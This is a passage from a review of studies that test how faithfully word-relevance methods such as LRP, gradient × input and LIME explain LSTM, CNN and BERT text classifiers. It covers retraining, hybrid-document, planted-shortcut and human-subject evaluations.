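Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words. With BERT on film-review sentences, replacing word vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token. Arras and colleagues used zeros in the newsgroup study. But Hase and colleagues tested only transformers, and zeros may have affected the newsgroup network less, because a zero vector adds nothing to its filters' outputs.

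### Removing words and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' solution, remove and retrain (ROAR), is to delete the highest-scoring inputs from both the training and test data and then train a new network. If the scores identified useful information, the new network should do worse than one trained on data with randomly chosen inputs deleted. They designed ROAR for images.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text. They point out that repetition can make a good explanation look bad. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a network may rely on *great*, but a new network trained without *great* can learn from *liked* instead. They therefore mask a tenth of the words, train a new network and use it to compute new scores, then repeat these steps until no words are left. Once *great* is masked, a faithful method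 should give *liked* a high score, so the next round will remove it.

They express the result as a percentage. Zero means performance fell no faster than with random masking, and 100 means it fell to its lowest level immediately. The table gives the results on their five non-artificial datasets for a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer and for RoBERTa, a later version of BERT.

| Task | LSTM: gradient length | LSTM: gradient × input | RoBERTa: gradient length | RoBERTa: gradient × input |
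|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 7.6 | 28.0 | 26.1 | 18.6 |
| Full film reviews | 3.1 | 28.4 | 25.4 | 16.9 |
| Logical relation of two sentences | 18.7 | −10.7 | 50.7 | 41.0 |
| Diabetes in health records | 57.4 | 33.7 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| Type of anaemia in health records | 1.0 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 8.8 |

Madsen and colleagues took derivatives for every word in the vocabulary instead of for the components of the word vector, so their gradient length does not necessarily rank words as SA does. With RoBERTa, gradient length did better than gradient × input on all of these tasks and on three artificial question-answering tasks, although the confidence intervals overlap on three of the eight tasks. With the LSTM, the better method depended on the task.

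On both sets of film reviews, gradient × input was clearly better for the LSTM. It had also outperformed SA in Arras and colleagues' deletion tests on film reviews, so that result held with retraining. Madsen and colleagues, who also did not test LRP, conclude that researchers need to test explanation methods separately for each task and model.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the scores. The retrained network can learn from words that the original ignored, so the test measures how much information the words carry about the class, which may differ from how much the original network used them. Madsen and colleagues accept that their results describe a type of network rather than any single trained one.

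Masking can also reveal the true class. Researchers compute the scores for that class, so if *bad* is strong evidence for a negative review, they mask it in negative reviews and leave it in positive ones. A new network can then learn to classify reviews that still contain *bad* as positive. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can only make a method look worse than it is.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) describes a similar leak in images when scores can be positive or negative. Removing the highest-scoring parts of an image leaves the parts with negative scores, and where these overlap the object, they help a new network recognize it. LRP's scores can also be positive or negative, so a retraining test might underrate it.

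Other image experiments show that ROAR can make scores look better than they are. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished heatmaps without using the network, so the processing could not add any information about how the network works. The ROAR results often improved anyway, apparently because blurry masks do better on the test. It is unclear whether anything similar happens with words, which don't blur into their neighbours as pixels do.

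Despite these problems, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts retraining among the more defensible tests of faithfulness, though it requires a lot of computation. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids repeated training by fine-tuning a model once on texts with masked words, much as Hase and colleagues did. Researchers can then mask words step by step and test the same model that produced the scores.

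### Hybrid documents

Poerner and colleagues avoided deletion by using hybrid documents, each a mix of ten sentences. If the network assigns a hybrid document to sci.space, its evidence presumably came from the sci.space sentences, so an explanation method scores a hit if the word it ranks highest is in one of them.

Besides the newsgroup hybrids, the researchers made hybrids of positive and negative reviews from Yelp, where people rate businesses. They left out hybrids whose predicted class matched none of the ten sentences. This excluded 14% to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids and almost none of the Yelp ones, leaving over 3,000 newsgroup hybrids and about 7,550 Yelp hybrids for each network.

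In addition to LRP and gradient methods, they tested DeepLIFT and LIMSSE. DeepLIFT works backwards through the network like LRP, but it divides up the difference between the text's class score and that of a baseline, a text of zero vectors. LIMSSE is their own variant of LIME. It takes 3,000 random snippets of one to six words from the text, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the results. The model has one weight per word position, and these weights are the relevance scores. The table uses the version that fits the class score.

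| Method | Newsgroups: CNN | Newsgroups: LSTM | Yelp: CNN | Yelp: LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 89% | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| DeepLIFT | 89% | 78% | 87% | 94% |
| LIMSSE | 89% | 83% | 91% | 93% |
| Gradient × input | 89% | 59% | 86% | 81% |
| Gradient length | 79% | 25% | 68% | 67% |
| Random word | 21% | 22% | 66% | 70% |

The bidirectional LSTM was slightly more accurate than the convolutional network on ordinary newsgroup posts (73.0% against 70.5%). But with the LSTM, gradient length, which ranks words exactly as SA does, was hardly better than a random choice. LRP beat gradient length by 10 points on the convolutional network and by 54 points on the LSTM, so testing only convolutional networks would have greatly underestimated the difference.

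On the Yelp hybrids, gradient length did no better than chance with the LSTM and barely better with the convolutional network. The random scores are high because there are only two classes, and a network usually predicts the one that more of the sentences support. These hybrids often mix praise and criticism, so ignoring the sign is especially harmful, as it was in SA's word lists for film reviews.

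Gradient × input outperformed LRP for the convolutional network on Yelp, reaching 95% when Poerner and colleagues applied it to the class probability instead of the class score. Probabilities also worked better than class scores on Arras and colleagues' misclassified film reviews, probably because the probability of one class also depends on the scores of the others.

### Why gradient × input failed on the LSTM

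LRP and gradient × input gave the same result for the newsgroup convolutional network, but LRP was 20 points better on the LSTM. In the LSTM, as in the film-review network, the two methods treat the gates and tanh differently.

Poerner and colleagues expected tanh to be the cause, because the memory of an LSTM can grow well beyond 1, where tanh is almost flat. They also tested a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler recurrent network with gates but no separate memory, whose state always stays between −1 and 1. On the GRU, gradient × input scored 79%, close to the 82% for LRP.

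Integrated gradients should largely correct for the small derivative where tanh is flat. If an input to tanh rises steadily from 0 to 3, the average derivative along the way is tanh(3)/3, the ratio that LRP uses in place of the derivative. But on the LSTM, integrated gradients scored 60%, only one point more than gradient × input. The researchers suggest that 50 steps from zero to the real input may have been too few. Alternatively, the gates may have caused the low score, because integrated gradients, like gradient × input, differentiates through them. The GRU result is evidence against this, because a GRU also has gates. The experiment shows that LRP worked better on this LSTM, but it does not establish why.

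### What a hit can show

A hybrid document jumps between topics, but each sentence remains intact, which is an advantage over deletion. The test assumes that a sentence from a class contains evidence for that class, which is not always true. A positive review may include a complaint, and many sentences in a sci.space post could have come from any newsgroup. Poerner and colleagues advise caution about the absolute percentages but consider the comparisons between methods valid. That seems reasonable for a gap of 54 points, but less so for the four points between LRP and LIMSSE on the newsgroup LSTM.

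The test also checks only the top word, so a heatmap that spreads colour over the whole text can still score a hit. In an example from a Yelp hybrid, the researchers thought LRP's heatmap looked "cleaner" than LIMSSE's because LRP assigned relevance to fewer words. LRP also takes much less computation, because LIMSSE needs 3,000 runs of the network for each text.

### Words marked by people

Poerner and colleagues compared the same methods with human judgments, using 188 posts from sci.med and sci.electronics. Sina Mohseni and Eric Ragan had published the posts with a list of relevant words for each. A method scored a hit if its top word was on the list. Excluding the posts that a network misclassified left between 137 and 150.

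| Method | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 79% | 74% |
| DeepLIFT | 80% | 70% |
| LIMSSE | 82% | 76% |
| Gradient × input | 79% | 14% |
| Gradient length | 74% | 7% |
| Random word | 8% | 6% |

With so few posts, the differences among the top three methods could be due to chance. The two gradient methods' scores on the LSTM are too low to be due to chance, and they agree with the results on newsgroup hybrids. These posts are ordinary, so the odd construction of the hybrids can't be why the gradient methods fail.

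People's choices are still a doubtful standard for faithfulness. In one of the posts, Joel Kolstad asked whether radio frequencies could measure distance. His surname occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in sci.electronics. LRP marked *Kolstad* as evidence for sci.electronics in the convolutional network, but the annotator had not marked it, because a surname has nothing to do with electronics. Poerner and colleagues think the network probably learned to use the name. If so, LRP correctly identified a word the network used, but a top score for *Kolstad* would have counted as a miss against the annotator's choices.

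LRP's agreement with the annotator therefore depends partly on whether the network learned to use sensible evidence. The comparison is most useful when the result is close to chance, as with gradient length on the LSTM. The LSTM classified most of the posts correctly, so it probably relied on the words people considered relevant at least some of the time.

### Finding the subject of a sentence

Topic and sentiment often depend on a few words or phrases, wherever they occur, but grammar can require a network to connect words that are far apart. In "the children with the telescope are home", the verb is plural because of *children*, although *telescope* is closer to it. Poerner and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict from the preceding words whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The LSTM processed words in one direction only and was 99.0% accurate on sentences from Wikipedia.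 They did not use a convolutional network for this task.

When the network predicted the verb's number correctly, the top word counted as a hit if it was the verb's subject. When the prediction was wrong, any noun with the predicted number counted as a hit. For example, a network that predicts a singular verb after "the children with the telescope" has probably relied on *telescope*. There were about 1.4 million correct predictions and 20,000 wrong ones.

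| Method | Correct prediction: top word is the subject | Wrong prediction: top word is a noun with the predicted number |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 86% | 52% |
| DeepLIFT | 85% | 52% |
| LIMSSE | 67% | 55% |
| Gradient × input | 73% | 46% |
| Gradient length | 63% | 19% |
| Last word before the verb | 66% | 25% |
| Random word | 27% | 12% |

Always choosing the last word before the verb would have found the subject more often than gradient length did. LIMSSE, the best method on newsgroup hybrids, was only a point better than choosing the last word. Its snippets contain at most six words, so it can't detect a connection between words further apart than that. In a long sentence about "detailed information about the return of the christian religion", it highlighted singular nouns whether or not they were the subject.

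LRP was among the best methods in this test and on the hybrids, so Poerner and colleagues recommend it, along with DeepLIFT, for both kinds of task. Occlusion of single words and a method that decomposes the LSTM's memory matched LRP's 86% on subjects but performed less consistently elsewhere.

Words other than the subject can also indicate whether a verb should be singular or plural. In "few if any events in history are", the word *few* suggests a plural verb, but choosing it as the most relevant word would count as a miss. This may explain some of LRP's misses, which occurred on 14% of correct predictions. Its result on wrong predictions is harder to judge, because a network may make a mistake without relying on any particular noun.

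### Networks with hand-set weights

In all of these tests, researchers infer what a trained network used from the task it performs. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this inference by setting the weights of four LSTMs by hand. Hao therefore knew exactly how the networks classified strings of symbols according to formal rules. All five methods in the study, including LRP, gradient × input and occlusion, produced some wrong heatmaps. LRP's good average results in other tests are therefore not enough reason to treat its scores as correct.

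Hand-built networks, like those for the toy arithmetic tasks described earlier, may behave very differently from networks trained on real text. As a compromise, researchers can train an ordinary network on real texts and add a few words whose importance they control.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added made-up words to training data so that these words determined the class. Such a pattern is called a shortcut because a model can use it to get the right answer without understanding the text. Shortcuts also occur in real data. Sentiment classifiers can learn to ignore most of a film review if it includes a rating such as "3 out of 10".

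They used three kinds of shortcut, which can be illustrated with made-up words A, B and C:

- Single word: a text with A belongs to class 0, and a text with B belongs to class 1.
- Word in context: A and B determine the class only if C is also present.
- Ordered pair: a text in which A comes before B belongs to class 0, and one in which B comes before A belongs to class 1.

To make a new training example, they took a real text, inserted the made-up words at random positions and changed the label to fit the rule. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the last two shortcuts, they also inserted single made-up words into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one word alone would not be enough to predict the label.

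They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, every model was at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right only half the time, no better than guessing. Training with shortcuts lowered accuracy on the original test texts by at most 0.6 points on average. The planted words must therefore have determined the predictions, and a good explanation method should rank them first.

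The researchers trained a bidirectional LSTM and BERT on film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The table shows how many of the top-ranked words were planted, counting only the top word for the single-word shortcut and the top two for the other shortcuts.

| Dataset | Shortcut | LSTM: gradient length | LSTM: gradient × input | BERT: gradient length | BERT: gradient × input |
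|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Single word | 95% | 100% | 99% | 29% |
| | Word in context | 50% | 76% | 99% | 58% |
| | Ordered pair | 51% | 92% | 100% | 31% |
| Full reviews | Single word | 100% | 100% | 99% | 59% |
| | Word in context | 50% | 35% | 87% | 35% |
| | Ordered pair | 52% | 81% | 96% | 50% |
| Comments | Single word | 37% | 100% | 99% | 41% |
| | Word in context | 54% | 68% | 99% | 43% |
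| | Ordered pair | 56% | 88% | 100% | 47% |

The better method depends on the model. For the LSTM, gradient × input was better in seven of the nine cases, equal in one and worse in one. For BERT, gradient length was far better in all nine. On the LSTM, gradient length did worse on the two-word shortcuts, usually finding one planted word and missing the other. In full reviews with an ordered pair, a reader would have to go down its ranking an average of 50 words to find both.

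The LSTM results are less extreme than those on newsgroup posts, where gradient length was hardly better than chance. One likely reason is that a planted word affects the class much more than any ordinary word does, and the text has no synonyms that could replace it.

### The sign of the scores in BERT

Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. This could explain why gradient length works well, but not why multiplying the gradient by the input makes the result much worse.

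The average rankings suggest that gradient × input often gave the planted word the wrong sign. In full reviews with a single planted word, it ranked that word first 59% of the time, but the word's average rank was 106, so its average rank in the other 41% of reviews must have been about 257. A random ranking put the planted word about 120th in the LSTM's version of these reviews, so they have about 240 words on average, and slightly more in BERT, which splits some words into pieces. So when gradient × input did not rank the planted word first, it usually ranked it very close to the bottom.

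The same calculation gives an average rank of about 24 for the sentences and 55 for the comments, again close to the length of the texts. A word at the bottom of the ranking has a large negative score, which marks it as evidence against the class it actually determined. Ranking words by the absolute size of their scores would be a simple way to check this, but Bastings and colleagues do not report doing so.

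Arras and colleagues and Poerner and colleagues studied convolutional networks and LSTMs, where the sign of a word's score was one of the main advantages of LRP and gradient × input over SA. In BERT, the sign seems to hurt gradient × input, and the length of the gradient, which has no sign, is a better guide to which words mattered. Madsen and colleagues' retraining tests support this, because gradient length also did better than gradient × input on RoBERTa, using real texts with no planted words.

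Bastings and colleagues did not test LRP, so these results do not show how it would have done. LRP's near-equivalence to gradient × input does not extend to LSTMs or BERT. For the LSTM, the more relevant evidence is from Poerner and colleagues, who found that LRP was clearly better than gradient × input.

### How much depends on the details

Small changes to a method had large effects in BERT. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the components of the gradient instead of taking its length, the share of single planted words found in sentences fell from 99% to about 42%. Integrated gradients found the planted word in full reviews 59% of the time with a baseline of zero vectors and 99% of the time with a baseline of mask tokens. A poor result for one version of LRP, or of any other method, may therefore be weak evidence about the other versions.

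Each result comes from a single trained model, so it is unclear how much retraining would change the figures. Madsen and colleagues consider planted shortcuts the most valid alternative to their own test, but they warn that a model may behave very differently on texts with a shortcut than on ordinary ones. A method that finds a planted word might still do badly when the evidence consists of many weak clues, as in most newsgroup posts.

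Identifying the right words also doesn't fully reveal the model's rule. When the correct label depends on word A coming before word B, a perfect heatmap would highlight both words, but it would look much the same whether the model used their order or only their presence.

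## What happened when people used the explanations

A relevance score can identify a word the classifier used and still not help the reader. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) tested whether people could use explanations from LRP and several other methods by giving participants three tasks that depended on them.

### Nine methods and 488 participants

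The researchers trained one convolutional network to classify Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, and another to sort abstracts from arXiv, an online repository of research papers, into computer science, mathematics and physics. Each network had 50 filters for each phrase length (two, three and four words) and an extra layer of 150 units between max pooling and the class scores. The F1 score was 0.90 for the review classifier and 0.94 for the abstract classifier. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's texts that a classifier finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. All F1 scores below are averages over the classes.

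Most of the methods selected three pieces of text as evidence for a prediction:

- Word-level LRP and DeepLIFT selected the highest-scoring words.
- Phrase-level LRP and DeepLIFT added up the word scores in every phrase of two to four words and selected the phrases with the highest totals.
- LIME selected words, using 5,000 altered copies of each text.
- Grad-CAM-Text, which the researchers adapted from a method for images, selected phrases that had given the network's filters their highest values.
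- A decision tree imitated the layers after max pooling, and the researchers showed the phrases behind its decisions. It often used fewer than three.
- Two baselines selected words or phrases at random.

Each task used 100 texts from each collection, half of them misclassified. Three paid online crowd workers answered each question about the Amazon reviews. The arXiv abstracts required more knowledge, so the researchers recruited graduates and postgraduate students in science and engineering, and each question went to one of them. The Amazon tasks had 367 participants and the arXiv tasks had 121.

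A correct answer scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not. Wrong answers scored −1 or −0.5. Two of the tasks had a "no preference" option, which scored 0.

### Choosing the better of two networks

For the first task, the researchers trained a worse network for each collection. The Amazon review network went through the training data once instead of eight times and had an F1 score of 0.81. The abstract network learned from only one subfield of each subject, such as quantum physics for physics, and had an F1 score of 0.85. Participants saw a text that both networks had put in the same class, with each network's evidence highlighted, and chose the more reasonable network.

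On Amazon reviews, no method was significantly better than random highlighting. The highest average score was 0.07, and workers who answered the same question agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. On arXiv abstracts, phrase-level LRP had the highest average score, 0.12, compared with −0.03 for word-level LRP and −0.12 for random phrases. Its advantage came from texts that both networks had classified correctly, where it scored 0.24, compared with −0.01 on misclassified texts.

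Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that the form of the highlights also influenced participants. When two explanations made about equal sense, participants preferred the one with more highlighted text, and some gave lower ratings to highlights that broke up a sentence awkwardly.

The explanations may have been accurate despite the low scores, because one text may contain too little information to tell the networks apart. A network that makes more mistakes overall can still classify a particular review for good reasons, and an accurate explanation of that decision would show nothing wrong.

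### Guessing the predicted class

In the second task, participants saw only the three pieces of evidence and guessed the class of the source text. The researchers used predictions that the network had given a probability above 0.9. An answer counted as correct if it matched the network's prediction, even when the prediction was wrong.

| Method | Amazon: all | Amazon: misclassified | arXiv: all | arXiv: misclassified |
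|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | .69 | .64 | .70 | .64 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | .65 | .66 | .53 | .41 |
| Decision tree | .64 | .59 | .51 | .32 |
| LRP, phrases | .26 | .08 | .44 | .39 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | .23 | −.01 | .38 | .28 |
| LRP, words | .13 | −.01 | .26 | .16 |
| DeepLIFT, words | .21 | .04 | .26 | .16 |
| Random phrases | .12 | .12 | .29 | .25 |
| Random words | .06 | .02 | .07 | .04 |

If every participant had been confident, LIME's score of 0.70 would mean that 85% of the answers were right in a choice between two classes, and word-level LRP's score of 0.13 on Amazon would mean that about 56% were right. On arXiv, random phrases did slightly better than word-level LRP, probably because a few consecutive words from an abstract often reveal its subject.

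Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that phrases worked better than words because phrases contain more information. They advise showing people the most relevant words from LRP or DeepLIFT in context. This seems sensible, but missing context can't be the whole problem, because LIME did best with only three single words.

They argue that LIME succeeded because it selects words whose absence greatly lowers the probability of the predicted class, and such words tend to be typical of that class. LRP instead explains a class score, and a word can raise the scores of several classes at once. But Grad-CAM-Text also explains the class score, and it did almost as well as LIME on Amazon reviews.

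Grad-CAM-Text is closely related to LRP, so the gap between them helps to locate the problem. It multiplies each filter's pooled value by the derivative of the class score with respect to that value. As in the newsgroup network, this is nearly the same as the relevance that LRP gives the filter. The methods differ in what they do next:

- Grad-CAM-Text ignores filters that lower the class score, while LRP includes them.
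- Grad-CAM-Text credits every word in a filter's phrase with the filter's full amount, while LRP divides the amount among the words, and some of them may receive negative shares.
- Grad-CAM-Text shows only phrases that a filter selected, while phrase-level LRP can show any phrase with a high total.

LRP's disadvantage probably comes from one or more of these differences, though the study did not test them separately.

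One misclassified Amazon review shows the kind of explanation participants were given. The review complained that a CD did not contain the songs listed, and the network classified it as negative although its label was positive. Word-level LRP gave its five highest scores to *it*, *bought*, a full stop, *listed* and a colon. LRP had done about as well as a variant of LIME on convolutional networks in the hybrid-document tests, but a full stop counts as a hit in those tests if it is in the right sentence, even though it tells a person nothing about the class.

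A low score in this task doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because the network may really have relied on the colon.

### Settling uncertain predictions

The third task used texts for which the network's highest class probability was below 0.7. Participants saw the predicted class, the probabilities, three pieces of evidence for the prediction and three against it, but not the text. They had to guess the true class and could not answer "no preference".

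| Method | Amazon: correctly classified | Amazon: misclassified | Amazon: all | arXiv: correctly classified | arXiv: misclassified | arXiv: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, phrases | .60 | −.43 | .08 | .60 | −.26 | .17 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | .51 | −.42 | .05 | .56 | −.45 | .06 |
| Decision tree | .60 | −.40 | .10 | .29 | −.50 | −.11 |
| LIME | .50 | −.45 | .02 | .31 | −.34 | −.02 |
| LRP, words | .50 | −.54 | −.02 | .33 | −.44 | −.06 |
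| Random phrases | .54 | −.55 | −.01 | .29 | −.25 | .02 |
| Random words | .53 | −.43 | .05 | .32 | −.30 | .01 |

Half of the predictions were wrong, so a participant who always accepted them with confidence would score 1 on the correct ones, −1 on the wrong ones and 0 overall. The Amazon results look much like this for every method, including random words. Participants seem to have accepted the displayed prediction whatever evidence came with it.

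Phrase-level LRP had the best overall score on arXiv. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think it worked because it gave good evidence for correct predictions but unconvincing evidence for wrong ones, which led people to look at the evidence against the wrong predictions. In one example, the network classified a computer science abstract as physics. LRP's evidence for physics included the machine learning phrases "derive policy gradients" and "armed bandit settings with". The participant recognized them and confidently chose computer science. LIME, by contrast, found good evidence both for and against predictions, which may have left people undecided.

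The scores for misclassified abstracts only partly support this explanation. Phrase-level LRP scored −0.26 on them and random phrases scored −0.25, so LRP did not help people catch mistakes any better than random phrases. LRP did better on correctly classified abstracts, where it scored 0.60 and random phrases scored 0.29. This is still useful, because Grad-CAM-Text produced a similar gain on correct predictions but also made people more likely to accept wrong ones.

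However, phrase-level LRP's lead over Grad-CAM-Text, 0.17 to 0.06, could easily be due to chance. Each answer scored at least 0.5 above or below zero, so an average over 100 answers has a standard error of roughly 0.05 to 0.1.

The study included neither SA nor an SVM, so it can't show whether people understand LRP better than SA, or a convolutional network's explanations better than a linear SVM's.

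### Guessing the prediction with the whole text in view

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, gave people a similar guessing task but let them read the whole text. The texts were film reviews and newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism. Nguyen tested explanations of logistic regression, a linear classifier like the SVM, and of a feedforward network with 512 hidden units, but showed participants only the network's explanations. The human experiment therefore does not compare linear and non-linear models either.

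Nguyen tested LIME, word omission (a form of occlusion based on the probability of the predicted class), a gradient method and random selection, but not LRP. Unlike SA, the gradient method kept the sign of the derivative, so its good results are not evidence that people can use SA.

Crowd workers saw each text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed what the network had predicted. They were told that the network could be wrong. Five workers judged each explanation, and 851 took part across the two collections.

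| Method | Film reviews: correct guesses | Newsgroup posts: correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient with sign | 85.1% | 79.0% |
| Word omission | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| Random words | 52.2% | 61.6% |

People could score well without using the highlights, because the network had classified most of the texts correctly. Someone who ignored the highlights and gave every text its true label would have matched the network's prediction for 62% of the film reviews and 69% of the posts. The misclassified texts are therefore more informative, and for these, good highlights clearly helped people recognize the network's prediction in this experiment. When the network had called a positive film review negative, workers guessed its prediction 36% of the time with ten random words and 73% of the time with ten words from the gradient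 method.

Nguyen also checked whether workers guessed more accurately with explanations that did well in deletion tests. One test counted how many words had to be deleted before the prediction changed, and the other measured the average fall in probability over the first ten deletions. The correlations with workers' accuracy were moderate at best. The strongest was 0.37, for positive film reviews that the network had classified as negative. For one group of correctly classified newsgroup posts, explanations that did better in the deletion tests went with slightly less accurate guesses.

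Nguyen's examples suggest why. In a post from the atheism newsgroup, the highlighted words included *thank*, *mail*, *discussions* and *seminary*. The network classified the post as Christian because these words were all more common in the Christianity newsgroup, and deleting a few of them changed its prediction. Workers, who could not have known that *thank* and *mail* were associated with Christianity, read the post and guessed atheism. The explanation identified words that mattered to the network, but people also needed to know which class each word supported. Nguyen suggests also showing the evidence against the prediction, or how often the highlighted words occur in each class.

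Nguyen also replaced some of the gradient method's top ten words with random ones. When eight were replaced, the share of correct guesses fell from 73% to 52% for positive reviews that the network had classified as negative, and it fell for every other group too. Deliberately worsening the explanations therefore made them less useful, although better deletion results did not always mean better guesses.

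### Helpful explanations of wrong answers

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, had people use LRP with a language model that answered questions about a passage of text. The 136 participants judged whether the model's answers were right, which is similar to judging a classifier's output, although question answering is not classification. Half of the answers were wrong by design. Participants saw highlights from a version of LRP, highlights from integrated gradients, highlights made by other people, written explanations or no explanation.

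Participants found the human highlights more helpful than those from LRP or integrated gradients, but the groups did not differ significantly in how well they did the task. Participants given no explanation did slightly better than those given LRP, human highlights or explanations written by ChatGPT. Integrated gradients received the lowest ratings, but the participants who saw them did best on the task. Across participants, those who trusted the model less and were less satisfied with its explanations tended to do better.

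Pafla and colleagues point out that an explanation can do harm by making a wrong answer look reasonable. They also acknowledge that distrust may have helped participants only because half the answers were wrong. With a more accurate model, participants who trusted it might have done better. These results are a reason not to use people's ratings as a measure of how much LRP helps them.

In a study of images, *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) also found that LRP, occlusion and a network that compares images with learned examples gave people a nearly equal understanding, even though they highlighted quite different regions. More recently, *Integrating Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Stable Diffusion for Enhanced Interpretability* reported that 35 people found an LRP-based tool accessible and effective. The tool showed how the words of a prompt affected a generated image,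 so the results provide little evidence about text classifiers.

Some evaluations compare word scores with people's judgments without asking anyone to use the scores. In *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026) compared scores for film reviews with a list of words that people had rated for sentiment. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues compared LRP scores with the words that readers of ten French newspaper texts had highlighted as signs of news or opinion. The readers highlighted fewer but longer passages, which fits the advice to show phrases. But agreement with such highlights does not show that people could use LRP to predict or correct a classifier.

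### Finding faults in a whole network

Explanations of single texts had hardly helped people choose between two networks. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) instead showed people what each filter of a network responded to across all its training texts, and let them disable the filters that looked wrong.

Their convolutional networks had only 30 filters. For each one, the researchers made a word cloud of the phrases that gave the filter its highest values in the training texts, with larger type for higher values. Ten crowd workers decided which class, if any, the phrases suggested. If the majority's choice differed from the class that the filter supported, the researchers disabled the filter. They then adjusted the output layer's weights on the original training data and left the filters unchanged.

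In a preliminary experiment on two datasets, people could tell from word clouds which filters mattered most. The researchers trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some filters would be poor, and ranked the filters by the workers' ratings. Disabling the ten best-rated filters lowered the F1 score from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the ten worst-rated raised it to 0.743, a small rise compared with the variation between training runs. With four categories of Amazon products, disabling the ten worst-rated filters lowered the score from 0.829 to 0.821, and disabling the ten best-rated lowered it to 0.744.

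The main experiments used training data with known faults. For two of the tasks, the researchers also measured gender bias. For each type of error, they compared the error rate on texts that mention men with the rate on all texts, did the same for women, and added the two differences. A total of zero means no bias. The table gives averages over three networks.

| Test texts | Filters disabled | F1 before and after | False-positive bias | False-negative bias |
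|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: surgeon or nurse | 11.3 | .950, .934 | .250, .163 | .338, .149 |
| Posts: abusive or not | 12 | .783, .770 | .232, .303 | .212, .220 |
| Newsgroups: Christianity or atheism | 14.3 | .853, .828 | – | – |
| Web pages: Christianity or atheism | 14.3 | .731, .799 | – | – |

The last two rows describe the same networks, which the researchers trained on newsgroup posts. Many filters for atheism responded to names, such as *Keith* and *Schneider*, which helped classify other posts but not web pages. Disabling these and other irrelevant filters slightly lowered the score on newsgroup posts but raised it by almost seven points on web pages. This is good evidence that people can use such explanations to correct a real fault. In another test, workers disabled six filters in networks trained on clothing reviews. The average score on reviews of other products and businesses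 improved, though the improvement was less clear.

The workers reduced gender bias in classifying the biographies but increased it in detecting abusive posts. Many of the remaining filters responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", so workers judged them relevant to abuse. One annotator then disabled every filter whose main phrases contained gendered words. This lowered the bias on these posts to 0.205 for false positives and 0.184 for false negatives, but it meant disabling 18 of the 30 filters and reduced the F1 score to 0.743. The word clouds let people identify the filters that responded to gendered words, but the effect on bias depended on the rule for choosing which filters to disable.

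FIND uses LRP, but we can learn little about LRP's word scores from FIND's success. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that the word clouds contain the phrases that max pooling selected. Tracing a filter's value back with LRP and keeping all words with non-zero scores gives the same phrases. A phrase's size in the cloud depends on the filter's value, not on how LRP divides that value among the words.

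With a bidirectional LSTM, the researchers did have to choose words by their LRP scores, and the results were less promising. On restaurant reviews, disabling the ten best-rated units lowered the F1 score by only 0.001, while disabling the middle ten lowered it by 0.014. The ratings were a somewhat better guide on Amazon products. The researchers suspect that the word clouds did not represent the units accurately. The network's units also overlapped so much that disabling 20 of the 30 lowered the score on restaurant reviews by less than four points, which makes any ranking of the units hard to test.

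Judging every filter also takes a lot of work. Ten opinions on each of the newsgroup network's 800 filters would require 8,000 answers.

### A linear model and a neural network

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people understood two classifiers that distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones: a linear bag-of-words model and BERT. Participants first practised with a classifier, some with explanations and some without. They then predicted its output on new reviews and edited reviews to reduce its confidence in its original prediction.

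With the linear classifier, people who had seen its word weights during practice lowered its confidence more than people who had seen no explanation. With BERT, common explanations of single predictions gave no such advantage. But people did lower BERT's confidence when they had seen the weights of a linear model trained to imitate it.

This is closer to a human comparison of linear and neural classifiers than anything in the newsgroup studies, and it does not support the idea that a neural network is easier to understand. It does not settle the dispute about convolutional networks and SVMs, because BERT is a different kind of network and the explanations took different forms. The result with the imitation model suggests that the form mattered a great deal. People can learn a linear classifier's fixed weights once and apply them to new reviews. Neither the heatmaps nor the EPI in the newsgroup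 study reflects this advantage of an SVM.

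## Relevance propagation in transformer language models

Transformers have largely replaced convolutional networks and LSTMs in text classification. Most are language models such as BERT or Llama, trained to predict words in very large amounts of text. A developer can turn one into a classifier by training it further on labelled texts, or can prompt it for the label. LRP needed new rules for two transformer components, attention and layer normalization.

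### Attention and layer normalization

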